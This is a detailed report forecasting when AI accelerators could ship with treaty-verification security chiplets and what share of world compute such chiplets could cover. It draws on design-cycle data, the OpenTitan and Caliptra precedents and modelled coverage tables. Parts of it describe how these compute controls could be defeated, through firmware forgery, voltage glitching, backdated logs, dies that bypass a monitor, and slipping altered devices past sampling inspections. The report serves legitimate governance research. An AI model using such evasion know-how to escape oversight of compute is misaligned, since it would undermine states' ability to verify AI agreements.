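# How soon AI accelerators could carry security chiplets, and how much compute a treaty could then verify

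## What a security chiplet is and which dates have to be forecast

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. NVIDIA's GPUs are the most common kind, and others include Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Companies train frontier models on thousands of accelerators, so checking the hardware is an obvious way to verify an international agreement on AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that states can put verifiable controls on computing power ("compute") more easily than on data or algorithms, because compute is physical. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, also counts compute among the most promising things to verify, either by controlling where the hardware goes or by changing its design.

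A security chiplet is a small, separate piece of silicon that the manufacturer builds into an accelerator's package to record, attest or limit what the accelerator does. States that distrust the accelerator's maker or owner could then check how the owner uses it. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of when such chiplets could ship. The published dates are for governance hardware on AI chips in general, so applying them to chiplets takes judgement.

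### Inside an accelerator package

A high-end AI chip is a package holding a dozen or more blocks of silicon. The blocks that do the arithmetic are called compute dies, a die being a single piece cut from a silicon wafer. The machines that print circuits on wafers can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) in one shot, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. The industry calls this area a reticle. Designers who want more circuitry than one reticle holds have to put several dies side by side. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*, NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has two compute dies at the reticle limit, 336 billion transistors and up to 288 gigabytes of memory.

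That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right next to the compute dies to keep the wiring between them short and dense. Rubin has eight stacks. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that NVIDIA has also moved Rubin's input and output circuits from the compute dies to small, separate dies. A die designed to work with others in one package is called a "chiplet", so accelerators already contain chiplets, though none of these were designed for treaty verification.

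All of these parts sit on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. Thousands of tiny solder joints called microbumps attach each die to it. On the underside, larger joints called C4 bumps connect the interposer to the substrate, a small circuit board that spreads the connections out to the pins or solder balls beneath the package. Data leaves and power enters by this route. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that voltage drops across the C4 bumps, and that it drops less when they are thicker. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most leading accelerators, calls its version of this assembly CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TrendForce (2026) reported in August that TSMC had packages of 5.5 reticles in volume production, which implies an interposer of about 4,700 square millimetres.

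Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (*2.5D Root of Trust*, 2026) observe that a single vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in each existing package of this kind, and a second company manufactures them. A security chiplet would depart from this practice because it is meant to be a part that the vendor's rivals, and the rivals of the vendor's government, can trust.

### What the die would do for a treaty

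In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe a small trusted processor that sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and signs claims about what the chip has done. They list many possible uses, three of which recur in treaty proposals.

Location is the least demanding thing to verify. A treaty might require that accelerators stay in declared data centres. The chiplet would use a secret key to sign replies to a trusted server nearby, and the server would time them. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signed reply that comes back within one millisecond came from at most 150 kilometres away. This check needs almost no access to the accelerator's data.

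Verifying a limit on training compute requires more, because a large training run is spread across thousands of chips. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 NVIDIA H100s over 54 days. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats that run as typical of frontier training at the time. A chiplet in each H100 package would have counted only 1/16,000 of the run. The chiplets therefore have to authenticate one another and add up their counts without missing or double-counting anything. A developer could then prove that a model took less than an agreed number of operations while keeping the exact number private.

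The most ambitious use is to check a declared workload. The developer names the model, code and data, and the hardware confirms that the accelerators ran exactly that workload. The obvious method is to redo a sample of the work. Petrie and Aarne would like the checking processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell, the generation before Rubin. This takes roughly 1/192 of a Blackwell's computing power, far more than a simple counter would need.

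The H100 already has built-in counters for operations, memory accesses and power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates them the weakest option against a determined adversary. A foreign government would also have to trust NVIDIA's account of the whole chip. A separate die can be small, simple and open to inspection, perhaps built around an existing open-source root of trust (the hardware that holds a device's keys and starts its chain of checks).

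Williams and colleagues object that a separate security chiplet can monitor only the traffic that reaches it, so a malicious die elsewhere in the package could send data around it. This objection applies fully to an observing die, which only reads signals. The accelerator's data must pass through an in-line die, so traffic on that path cannot avoid it, but the die can slow the accelerator down. Williams and colleagues would rather put the security logic into the interposer itself, and report an average slowdown of about 4% for one version. They measured it on a 64-core general-purpose processor running ordinary benchmark programs, which is weak evidence about an accelerator that moves terabytes a second to and from its HBM. The choice between a chiplet and an interposer matters less for forecasting dates, because the manufacturer has to make either one before assembly.

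*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides verification into checking declared uses of compute and making sure that there are no undeclared ones. A security chiplet helps with checking declared uses, and with accounting for the time of the accelerators that carry it, but it gives no information about accelerators that lack one. The value of the scheme therefore depends on what share of the world's compute has the chiplet.

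### Why nobody can add the die afterwards

Engineers add a security block to the compute die when they design that die, and the factory adds a chiplet when it assembles the package. A technician can plug in a module outside the package, such as a card in a server's expansion slot or a replacement network card, years after the accelerator was sold.

A security chiplet cannot be added after the package is assembled. The factory first makes the interposer, with wiring and contact pads only where the designers planned a die. It then bonds the compute dies and HBM stacks onto those pads, fills the gaps under them with resin, moulds the assembly together and mounts it on the substrate. A die added after that would have no pads or wiring to connect to. Replacing the interposer would mean removing every compute die and memory stack without damage. The joints are hard even to inspect. *Design Guidelines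 for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) examines X-ray images of an older NVIDIA accelerator, the P100, and identifies the area around the microbumps as the most difficult part of the package to inspect.

Putting old compute dies on a new interposer would not help much either. An in-line chiplet needs a die-to-die link, the short and dense connection between two dies in one package. Engineers have to include the compute die's half of that link before tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory. Petrie and Aarne conclude that integrated hardware "cannot be added to existing accelerators". Accelerators sold before the first one with a chiplet will therefore never have one.

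### No accelerator carries one yet

As of early December 2026, no vendor appears to ship, or to have announced, an accelerator with a separate die made for treaty verification. Ansari's April review lists on-chip compute metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and cites an earlier finding that no functional prototypes existed.

The closest products to a security chiplet are the tamper-resistant Versal devices that AMD announced on 12 November 2026 (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). These chips combine processors with reprogrammable logic for defence, finance and infrastructure equipment. AMD bonds a protection die full of sensors onto the back of the compute die. If someone removes or damages the protection die, the device will not start.

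So a large vendor is willing to sell a product with a security die inside the package, though AMD's die only partly resembles a treaty die. It protects the owner's secrets from an attacker, while a treaty die would have to withstand attacks by the owner. AMD designed both dies itself, and no foreign government has to approve them. The devices also have much less computing power, at up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations for Rubin.

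AMD already sells standard versions of these devices with the same footprint, but *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports samples of the new versions in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. That is roughly 14 to 20 months from announcement to production for a company adding its own die to its own existing product, not counting any time AMD had already spent on the design.

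### Four stages, and two different dates

Between a political decision and a fleet of accelerators that a treaty can rely on, four things have to happen:

1. Governments and vendors agree on a die, and engineers qualify it, which means showing that it works and survives years of heat and load in a real package.
2. A vendor designs the die into a particular accelerator generation. If the decision comes after that generation's package freeze, the point past which a new die would delay the launch, the die has to wait for a later one.
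3. Production ramps up from a few samples to volume shipment.
4. Accelerators with the die replace, or at least come to outweigh, those without it.

The stages overlap somewhat. A vendor could reserve a place for the die before it is finished, and replacement begins with the first shipment.

Two published estimates cover parts of this path. Ansari cites one by Aarne and colleagues, who estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and that sufficiently wide deployment would take another 4 years, or 5.5 to 8 years in all. Petrie and Aarne estimate 1 to 4 years to get changes into all leading accelerator designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new hardware to displace the old in frontier development, or 3.7 to 7.9 years in all. The two estimates are not independent, since Onni Aarne worked on both. Petrie and Aarne call their 1 to 4 years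 a rough estimate, because NVIDIA does not publish its engineering timelines. Their displacement figure is better supported, since it draws on data from the research institute Epoch AI on NVIDIA's installed computing power.

Petrie and Aarne count from when the manufacturer begins active work, so their estimate excludes any time states spend negotiating over the die beforehand. If a manufacturer had started in December 2026, their estimate would put completion between the summer of 2030 and the autumn of 2034.

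In both estimates, much of the wait comes after the hardware exists, so a forecast needs two dates. The first is when volume shipment begins, at the end of the third stage, and the second, which can be years later, is when coverage is high enough for a treaty to rely on.

An invented example shows the gap. Suppose the world has 100 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2029, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, and none of the accelerators have chiplets. Suppose also that the first accelerators with chiplets ship in volume in autumn 2030, that every new accelerator has one by 2033, and that operators retire nothing.

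| Year | New compute | Of which with chiplet | Fleet at year's end | Coverage share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50 | 2 | 150 | 1% |
| 2031 | 75 | 25 | 225 | 12% |
| 2032 | 100 | 75 | 325 | 31% |
| 2033 | 150 | 150 | 475 | 53% |

If the first accelerators with security chiplets shipped in 2030, a treaty that relied on them that winter would cover about 1% of the world's compute. Coverage would pass 50% during 2033. If no accelerators were retired, the fleet would have to grow to 2,230 units for coverage to reach 90%. That would happen in late 2037, seven years after the first shipment, if new production kept rising by 50% a year after 2033.

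The absolute numbers are worse than the percentages, with 223 units of compute lacking a chiplet at the end of 2033. That is more than twice the entire 2029 fleet, because vendors kept selling accelerators without chiplets while production of the new ones grew. A state that wanted to train a model secretly would have many accelerators without chiplets to use. If operators had scrapped the original 100 units by the end of 2033, coverage that year would have risen to 67%.

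## Agreeing on a security die and getting it ready for production

A vendor cannot reserve space in the package for a security die until its engineers know how big the die is, which signals it needs and who will supply it. Those details depend on joint decisions by governments that do not trust each other.

### What states have to settle

The die's functions matter most, because they determine its size and what it must connect to. Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a complete system. A die that only proves its location needs little more than a secret key, an accurate clock and circuits for signing messages. A die that counts the operations in a training run also needs access to the accelerator's data, authenticated links to the dies in other packages and memory for months of logs. An in-line die has to encrypt traffic as fast as it passes, and Petrie and Aarne call for 800 or 1,600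 gigabits a second on a network card.

Every version needs secure boot, a start-up check that lets the die run only firmware with a valid signature. It also needs protection against voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply at the moment of the signature check so that the die accepts forged firmware.

States also have to agree on what kind of attacker the die must resist. If the treaty only calls for verification, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that tampering leaves evidence, so that nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. If the die must also prevent forbidden uses, it has to disable the accelerator before an attacker gets through, which is harder to build. In a companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) add that an attacker needs a large number of dies to evade a limit on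 training but may need only one to steal a model.

Several vendors have to share one interface, including both the physical link and the messages that cross it. Otherwise, each accelerator will need its own security die and its own review.

To guard against tampering at the factory, Aarne and Petrie would have someone other than the manufacturer test every die, send dies to test sites at random, and station a representative of each bloc in the plant. They also suggest taking apart and imaging about one finished device in a thousand. If a cheat slips *n* altered devices into production and inspectors sample a fraction *p*, the chance that they pick at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Sampling one in a thousand gives a 63% chance if there are 1,000 altered devices and 95% if there are 3,000. Inspectors would almost certainly sample at least one of 16,000 altered devices, the number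 of devices Meta used to train Llama 3, but a cheat who needed only one to steal a model would escape the sample 99.9% of the time. Sampling an altered device catches the cheat only if imaging reveals the alteration.

Lastly, states must decide who can change the firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose that the die accept an update only when *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. If *k* is too low, one bloc can change the firmware alone, and if it is too high, one state can block a security fix. States must settle this before production because the factory has to load the initial list of signers into the die.

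### Vetting, joint design or two rival dies

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to arrive at hardware that rival states would accept.

States could vet an existing design, which should be the quickest option and requires only one security die per package. Aarne and Petrie consider commercial security blocks a poor place to start because companies build them against weaker attackers, rush them to market and tie them closely to their other proprietary circuits. Open-source designs avoid most of these problems, but a reviewer may still suspect a weakness too subtle to find. There is some precedent for this, as people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie think a detailed international review, with a justification for every design choice, could probably settle such doubts, though very suspicious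 states may still refuse the design.

Those states would want to design a new die jointly, because a backdoor is harder to hide from a colleague who asks for a reason at every step. The package again needs one die, but the schedule is the longest of the three because the negotiation continues through the whole design. Aarne and Petrie think the case for joint work is strongest for the tamper-resistant enclosure. Engineers can check a processor's logic by formal proof, but physical defences are much harder to check that way.

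The remaining option is to fit two dies, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. All data passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Neither bloc has to trust the other's die, and third countries can trust the pair as long as the blocs do not collude. The second die takes up additional area in every package. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that the overhead might rise from 5% to 10%. One bloc could also sabotage the other's accelerators by making its own die disagree. As a remedy, Petrie and Aarne mention three processors and a two-thirds vote, which would require a third die.

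Redundancy probably saves less time than it seems to. The blocs can design their dies in parallel, but the specification has to be exact enough for two independent dies to give identical outputs, and the vendor has to wait for the slower bloc. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trust, to protect the circuit that compares the outputs.

Aarne and Petrie would mix these approaches, for instance by vetting existing processor logic while designing the enclosure jointly. They also expect an international body to start with a stopgap standard based on existing technology, which seems right and is the main reason to think this stage could be short.

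### Why 40 person-years is not a date

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open-source guarantee processor, their name for the trusted processor beside the accelerator, would take 10 to 40 person-years to design, after 2 to 4 spent studying existing options. Adapting tamper-evidence methods, such as seals and cameras, would take another 2 to 10. Their estimates for the software that describes and checks workloads come to 28 person-years for a basic version and at least 38 for a more sophisticated one. The total is roughly 42 to 92 person-years, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million.

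These figures apply only loosely to a chiplet. Petrie and Aarne planned the processor mainly for a network card, with a chiplet as a possible later use, and the tamper evidence for existing data centres. They also wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unachievable for anything inside the package.

A team of 80 engineers would not finish 40 person-years of work much sooner than a team of 20, even though simple division gives six months for the larger team and two years for the smaller one. Either team has to wait for the factory to return the silicon before testing it, and extra engineers do not shorten that wait. If a test finds a serious fault, the team has to correct the design and wait for another batch. Outside reviewers also need a design that has stopped changing. Few people have the necessary expertise, and fewer still would be acceptable to all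 the rival governments.

### How long OpenTitan and Caliptra took

Two open-source roots of trust give a better idea of how long this work takes. Google began OpenTitan in 2018 with the British non-profit lowRISC and announced it in November 2019. Its first chip, Earl Grey, is a separate security chip rather than a block inside a larger one, so it is the closer precedent for a chiplet. According to OpenTitan's published timeline, the engineers froze the design in June 2023, taped it out that November and had validated chips in February 2024. Production of the commercial version started a year later, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025).

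Chromebooks became the first volume product with the OpenTitan chip when they went on sale in March 2026. Google said in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) that it expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later that year. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, published after the Chromebook launch, still described that deployment as coming soon.

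Caliptra moved faster. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded it in 2022, and it joined the CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware consortium, that December. NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023) covers an outside review of version 0.9 in August and September 2023. Version 1.0 followed in early 2024. A roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) puts version 2.0 in April 2025 and version 2.1 that September. By August 2026 the developers were working on version 2.2 (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

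It is less clear when the first Caliptra product shipped in volume. Shah (2024), in *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*, reported that chips would start to appear in 2026. But in October 2024 the storage company ScaleFlux announced a controller for solid-state drives with Caliptra inside, and DBTA's *ScaleFlux to Accelerate Innovation with Expanded Storage and Memory Technology* reported that ScaleFlux's partners would be able to start production in 2025. ScaleFlux's next controller complies with Caliptra 2.0, and samples were due to reach key customers in the last quarter of 2026, according to StorageNewsletter's *ScaleFlux Unveils PCIe Gen6 SSD and CXL Memory Controllers* (2026). That is 18 to 20 months after version 2.0, and volume shipment would come later.

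| Milestone | OpenTitan (Earl Grey) | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch | November 2019 | Late 2022 |
| First stable design | June 2023 | Early 2024 |
| First silicon | Validated February 2024 | Samples due soon after October 2024 |
| First volume product | March 2026 | Expected in 2025 or 2026, date unconfirmed |

OpenTitan took 76 months from announcement to product, 43 of them before the design freeze. Production started 20 months after the freeze. Caliptra went from launch to a stable design in about 16 months, partly because each company builds its circuitry into its own chip, so the project doesn't tape out or manufacture a chip itself.

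Decisions are also easier to reach in Caliptra than they would be for a treaty die. Caliptra's four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so any three can overrule the fourth. The United States and China are unlikely to accept being outvoted on such a die. Even for companies with a shared commercial interest, it is "challenging to align partners", according to the project's CHIPS Alliance specification.

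Neither project has had to satisfy a hostile government. All four Caliptra founders are American companies, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024) lists nine OpenTitan coalition members, none from mainland China. Chinese reviewers could read all the code, but they would be reviewing it as outsiders.

The review could also force a second tape-out. Fraunhofer AISEC attacked both engineering and production versions of the OpenTitan chip, and the work led to hardening measures for future tape-outs. Google could ship the existing chip in Chromebooks and improve the next one, but a state that relies on the die to catch a rival cheating might insist on the improved version from the start.

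However, a treaty die can reuse much of these projects' work. OpenTitan's designers were doing something new, and Caliptra already includes parts of their design. Both designs mainly establish a device's identity and check its firmware, so engineers would still have to add the circuits that observe the accelerator.

### Signatures that outlast the accelerator

A die proves its claims by signing them digitally with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. To forge a signature, an attacker has to solve a mathematical problem that is supposed to be too hard. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the most widely used kinds. Post-quantum signatures rely on other problems that, as far as anyone knows, quantum computers cannot solve efficiently.

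Firmware updates can replace only some of a die's cryptography. At start-up, code fixed in the silicon checks the signature on the firmware. If attackers can forge that signature, they can load firmware that reports whatever they like. A legitimate update can't fix this, because the fixed code would still accept forged firmware. The attackers could also produce backdated logs, so old records would become unreliable too. The signature scheme therefore has to stay secure until the last accelerator with the die is retired. If engineers froze a design in 2028 and vendors fitted it from 2030 to 2033, some of those accelerators could still be running in 2038.

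In November 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft timetable (IR 8547) that would disallow RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035 as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography. A die that supports only those signatures could lose its approval while its accelerator is still in use.

The choice among post-quantum signatures is harder. The security of ML-DSA, NIST's main standard for them, depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve. NIST approved SLH-DSA as a backup in case ML-DSA proves vulnerable. SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint, so lattice attacks would not affect it.

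It would be sensible to use SLH-DSA for the start-up check, because nobody can repair that check later. Google did this in the first OpenTitan chip, and the second generation will add ML-DSA for start-up and attestation. SLH-DSA is probably too slow for location replies that have to return within a millisecond, so the die would need ML-DSA as well. It could sign its most important reports with both, so that a forger would have to break both. That might also reassure a government that doubts any single American standard because of Dual_EC_DRBG.

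Late changes to the cryptography are slow because much of it is in hardware. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft post (Bryankel, 2025), reports that cryptographic accelerators and key-handling circuits make up about 62% of Caliptra's 1.64 million logic gates. Caliptra gained ML-DSA in version 2.0, about 14 months after version 1.0, although that release also added many other features. A treaty die that starts from a current version of either project could avoid most of this delay.

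### Low, middle and high estimates

No source gives a figure for this stage as a whole, so the estimates below build mostly on the two precedents. They cover the time from the decision date to a production-ready die.

| Months | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on requirements and finish the design | 4 | 22 | 43 |
| From design freeze to start of production | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Second tape-out after review | 0 | 0 | 9 |
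| Total | 24 | 42 | 72 |

The low figure, 24 months, assumes that states accept an existing open-source design as a stopgap and ask for only simple functions, such as proof of identity and location. Four months for the agreement and the changes is very optimistic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that one version of Petrie and Aarne's system could be designed and tested in under two years. They had in mind a device added to existing chips, which avoids having to fit a die into a package.

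The middle figure, 42 months, allows six months to agree on requirements and 16 to extend an existing design with the circuits that monitor the accelerator. Caliptra also took 16 months to reach version 1.0. A team of 20 would put in about 27 person-years in that time, which is within Petrie and Aarne's range. The remaining 20 months come from OpenTitan's schedule. This stage could be shorter if governments paid for speed, since OpenTitan spent 12 of those months between validated chips and the start of production. It could also take longer, because OpenTitan didn't need any foreign government's approval. The middle figure also seems reasonable for two rival dies, if each bloc has a design to start from.

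The high figure, 72 months, is for a new joint design that takes as long as OpenTitan did to reach a freeze. It also includes a second tape-out, with eight months to repeat OpenTitan's path from freeze to validated chips and one month for tests. The high figure could rise further if talks broke down, while a legal mandate might lower any of the three figures. If the decision came in January 2027, the die would be ready in January 2029 in the low case, July 2030 in the middle case and January 2033 in the high case.

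## The accelerator design cycle and the last point at which a die can be added

A security die reaches customers only when a vendor builds an accelerator that includes it. In the middle estimate, the die is ready for production 42 months after the decision date. If the vendor started planning the package only then, the first accelerator with the die would follow years later. The length of that delay depends on how long an accelerator takes to design and how early the vendor fixes the package layout.

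### From the decision to build a chip to volume shipment

Vendors say little about their schedules. In one of the clearest public statements, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Google takes about 18 months to go from deciding to build a chip to handing the design to TSMC. He later put the design work at 12 to 18 months for a team of 150.

In that time, engineers define the architecture, which covers what the compute dies do, how much memory they have and how the parts connect. They write the logic, check it, and turn it into a layout of transistors and wires. AMD (2024) describes checking by simulation and formal proof, followed by emulation, in which reprogrammable chips imitate the new design so that engineers can test it under realistic conditions before the chip is made.

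After tape-out, the factory takes three to five months to make the first chips on its most advanced processes, according to Dean, and that time is getting longer because newer chips have more layers of wiring. Engineers then power up this "first silicon", look for faults and send samples to customers.

If engineers find a serious fault, they may have to change the design and buy new masks, the stencils used to print circuits on the wafer. AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, told Cutress in *An Interview with AMD CTO Mark Papermaster* that a set of masks costs many millions of dollars. AMD has usually planned two versions of each CPU, but it intends to sell the first version of almost every GPU because software can work around many of a GPU's faults. AMD's accelerators therefore usually have no planned second version to which a late die could be added.

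NVIDIA's Rubin gives an idea of how long the work after tape-out takes, with at least 13 to 15 months between tape-out and launch. In August 2025 NVIDIA announced that the chips were already in the factory (TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab*). At the start of 2026 it was promising availability in mid-year (TechSpot, 2026). In July 2026 its engineers were still testing complete racks in a laboratory, months ahead of an autumn launch (GamesBeat's *Welcome to the house that built Vera Rubin*).

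| Stage | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to tape-out | 12–18 | Dean, on Google's chips |
| Making the first silicon | 3–5 | Dean |
| First silicon to launch | 8–12 | Rubin's dates, less the factory time |
| Total | 25–33 | |

The total is close to other estimates, although it mixes two companies and Rubin is more complicated than a single chip. Dean said that chip designers have to guess two to two and a half years ahead what AI researchers will want. Cutress put the normal cycle at two or three years, after five to seven years of exploratory work with the factories. DigiTimes also reported two years or more, but that figure came from a talk by Dean, so it adds little.

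### The package work that runs alongside

Package engineers have to start before the compute die is finished, working from a floorplan that shows where each die and memory stack will sit. Designers using the method in *2.5D Root of Trust*, which puts security logic into the interposer, derive the interposer's outline from the floorplan of the whole system. When they buy a finished die from another company, they can move it around the interposer but cannot change anything inside it.

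The interposer also affects the dies. *DarwinWafer* (2025) describes a wafer-sized processor for brain-like computing, whose designers used a planning tool to place every microbump early. The bump positions and the interposer's design rules determined the size and shape of the dies, and the designers adjusted each die's layout to match. Moving one die late in the process can therefore mean redoing work on its neighbours.

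Engineers then build test packages. *Readying the supply chain for chiplets and heterogeneous integration* (2024), by Amkor, which assembles packages for chip vendors, recommends making the test version as complex as the final product. Engineers run a chain of electrical connections through the places under most stress, such as die corners and the gaps between dies, so they can detect a cracked joint when it breaks the chain. They usually use dummy dies, which are much cheaper than working ones, and heat and cool the package many times. A security die would add corners and gaps that the earlier test packages did not have.

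The vendor also has to qualify each supplier's HBM stacks at full speed and temperature beside the compute dies. A security die near a stack would change the heat around it, so the vendor would probably have to repeat some of these tests.

These problems affect one another, and IEEE (2026) covers die-to-die signals, power delivery, heat, warpage and testing together in a single chapter on "co-design" in its packaging roadmap. None of these sources gives the length of the package work in months, so the package freeze date has to be estimated from the rest of the schedule.

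### What has to be settled by the package freeze

Before the freeze, the vendor needs four pieces of information about the security die:

- its outline, including its height, so that the engineers can leave room for it;
- its bump map, which gives the position and purpose of every microbump;
- its power, both how much it draws and how much heat it gives off;
- its interface, meaning the link to the compute die and the messages that cross it.

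AMD gives a similar list of what the makers of a chiplet and a package must plan together: footprint, the length of chip edge available for connections, routing, power and heat. In *Business Analysis of Chiplet-Based Systems and Technology* (2023), Hempel, Ramamurthy and colleagues argue that the architecture of a multi-die system has to be worked out at the start of the design cycle, because the choice of dies affects both the links and the package.

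That advice applies most strongly to an in-line die, because the compute die needs a fast link to it and the architects have to allow for the delay it adds. The freeze for an in-line die therefore comes near the start of the design, about 30 months before volume shipment.

A die that only receives and signs readings from the accelerator needs much less bandwidth. *Optimizing Chiplet Disaggregation with Package Technology* (Uehling, Pontes and colleagues) points out that two dies in a package can communicate over the simple serial links used between chips on a circuit board. Four data wires at 100 megahertz carry 400 megabits a second, or 800 if data moves on both halves of each clock cycle. By comparison, the lowest rate for the standard-package version of Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), an open standard for die-to-die links, is 64 gigabits a second.

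A vendor could add a slow link later in the design, perhaps until about six months before tape-out, when the floorplan and bump positions would have to be final. The six months is an assumption. Adding it to Rubin's 13 to 15 months from tape-out to shipment puts the deadline about 20 months before shipment. But a slow link can only carry summaries, such as a count of operations, so a foreign government would have to trust the counters on the vendor's compute die.

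Even a slow link takes up space on the compute die, and Uehling and colleagues describe a chiplet interface as "dead" space in any product that doesn't use it. A vendor unsure whether a treaty would happen might be reluctant to include the interface.

### What can follow later

The vendor doesn't need a finished security die at the freeze. Engineers can still change the die's logic afterward, as long as the die stays within the agreed outline and power limit and keeps the same bumps and interface. They can change its firmware even after the accelerator ships, if the agreed signers approve.

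In the meantime, the vendor works from models. Hempel and colleagues list what a chiplet supplier should provide, including thermal, mechanical, power, signal and test models. For an unfinished die, the supplier would have to give worst-case values, which means reserving somewhat more area and power than the die will probably use. A reprogrammable die would allow changes to the logic even later, but states would then have to control who could load a new circuit.

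UCIe would help because it already defines bump maps for both standard and advanced packages, so states would not have to invent their own. But Hempel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the industry did not yet have the infrastructure to test whether dies from different companies work together. AMD says it will support outside dies over UCIe, and offers to combine another company's circuits with its own. In its scheme, a central AMD "anchor" die acts as the root of trust for the whole package. That is awkward for a treaty die, which has to be trustworthy even if AMD's die is not.

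Because so much can follow the freeze, the agreement and design stages can overlap. The middle estimate of 42 months was 6 months to agree on requirements, 16 to extend an existing design and 20 to reach production. If engineers settle the four items listed above four months into the design work, in month 10, and a vendor then takes 36 months on average (explained below) to ship an accelerator with that die, the first accelerator would ship in month 46. It would ship in month 78 if the vendor waited for a production-ready die before planning the package.

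That would save more than two and a half years, but the schedule is tight. If the security die kept to OpenTitan's pace, validated chips would be ready in month 30, about two months before the accelerator's tape-out. Production of the security die would start in month 42, leaving four months to assemble packages in quantity. A vendor whose next accelerator was due in month 40 would have to launch before the security die was in production. The vendor could put blank silicon in the reserved place, but nobody could replace the blank afterwards.

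### Yearly launches do not mean one-year designs

NVIDIA used to launch a new AI chip about every two years. In June 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised a "one-year rhythm" and announced Rubin, less than three months after unveiling Blackwell and before Blackwell had shipped (NBC New York (2024)). Rubin was due to launch in autumn 2026, more than two years after the announcement.

NVIDIA can launch every year because it develops several generations at once. Huang said at its 2026 developer conference that the company decided on a complete redesign of its systems when Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, was at its peak (NVIDIA (2026)). AMD's generations overlap too. According to HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI450 Is Coming In 2026 To Challenge NVIDIA's Vera Rubin* (2025), AMD had launched its MI350 accelerator a few months earlier and already had successors scheduled for 2026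 and 2027.

If the freeze comes 30 months before shipment and a generation ships every 12 months, two or three generations at any time have passed the freeze but not yet shipped. A die whose outline was agreed in December 2026 would miss all of them and could not ship before mid-2029.

Vendors have a strong reason not to delay a generation for a new part. Hempel and colleagues cite a McKinsey study in which launching a product six months late cost up to 33% of its after-tax profit, while spending 50% more on development but launching on time cost 3.5%. When Google's engineers designed their second AI chip, they planned to invent no more than necessary so that they could meet an aggressive schedule, according to a presentation by Jouppi.

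### How long a die has to wait

Let *f* be the number of months between a generation's package freeze and its volume shipment, and *c* the number of months between generations, and therefore between freezes. A die whose details are settled just before a freeze ships *f* months later, or *f* + *c* months later if it just misses the freeze. If it is equally likely to be ready at any point between two freezes, it waits an average of *c*/2 months for the next one, so the average time to shipment is *f* + *c*/2 months.

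With *f* = 30 and *c* = 12, the die ships 30 to 42 months after its details are settled, or 36 on average.

The value of *c* is less certain than NVIDIA's slogan suggests. Blackwell began ramping around the end of 2024 and Rubin was due to launch in autumn 2026, nearly two years later, with a refreshed Blackwell in between. If a vendor could add a die only to an entirely new package, *c* would be about 24 months.

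| Type of die | *f* | *c* | Range (months) | Average (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow link, yearly opportunities | 20 | 12 | 20–32 | 26 |
| In-line, yearly opportunities | 30 | 12 | 30–42 | 36 |
| Slow link, opportunities every two years | 20 | 24 | 20–44 | 32 |
| In-line, opportunities every two years | 30 | 24 | 30–54 | 42 |

The formula assumes that nobody plans around the freeze. If a vendor told governments its freeze dates in confidence, they could aim for one, and the wait would be close to *f*. But missing that date by a week would add a full cycle to the wait.

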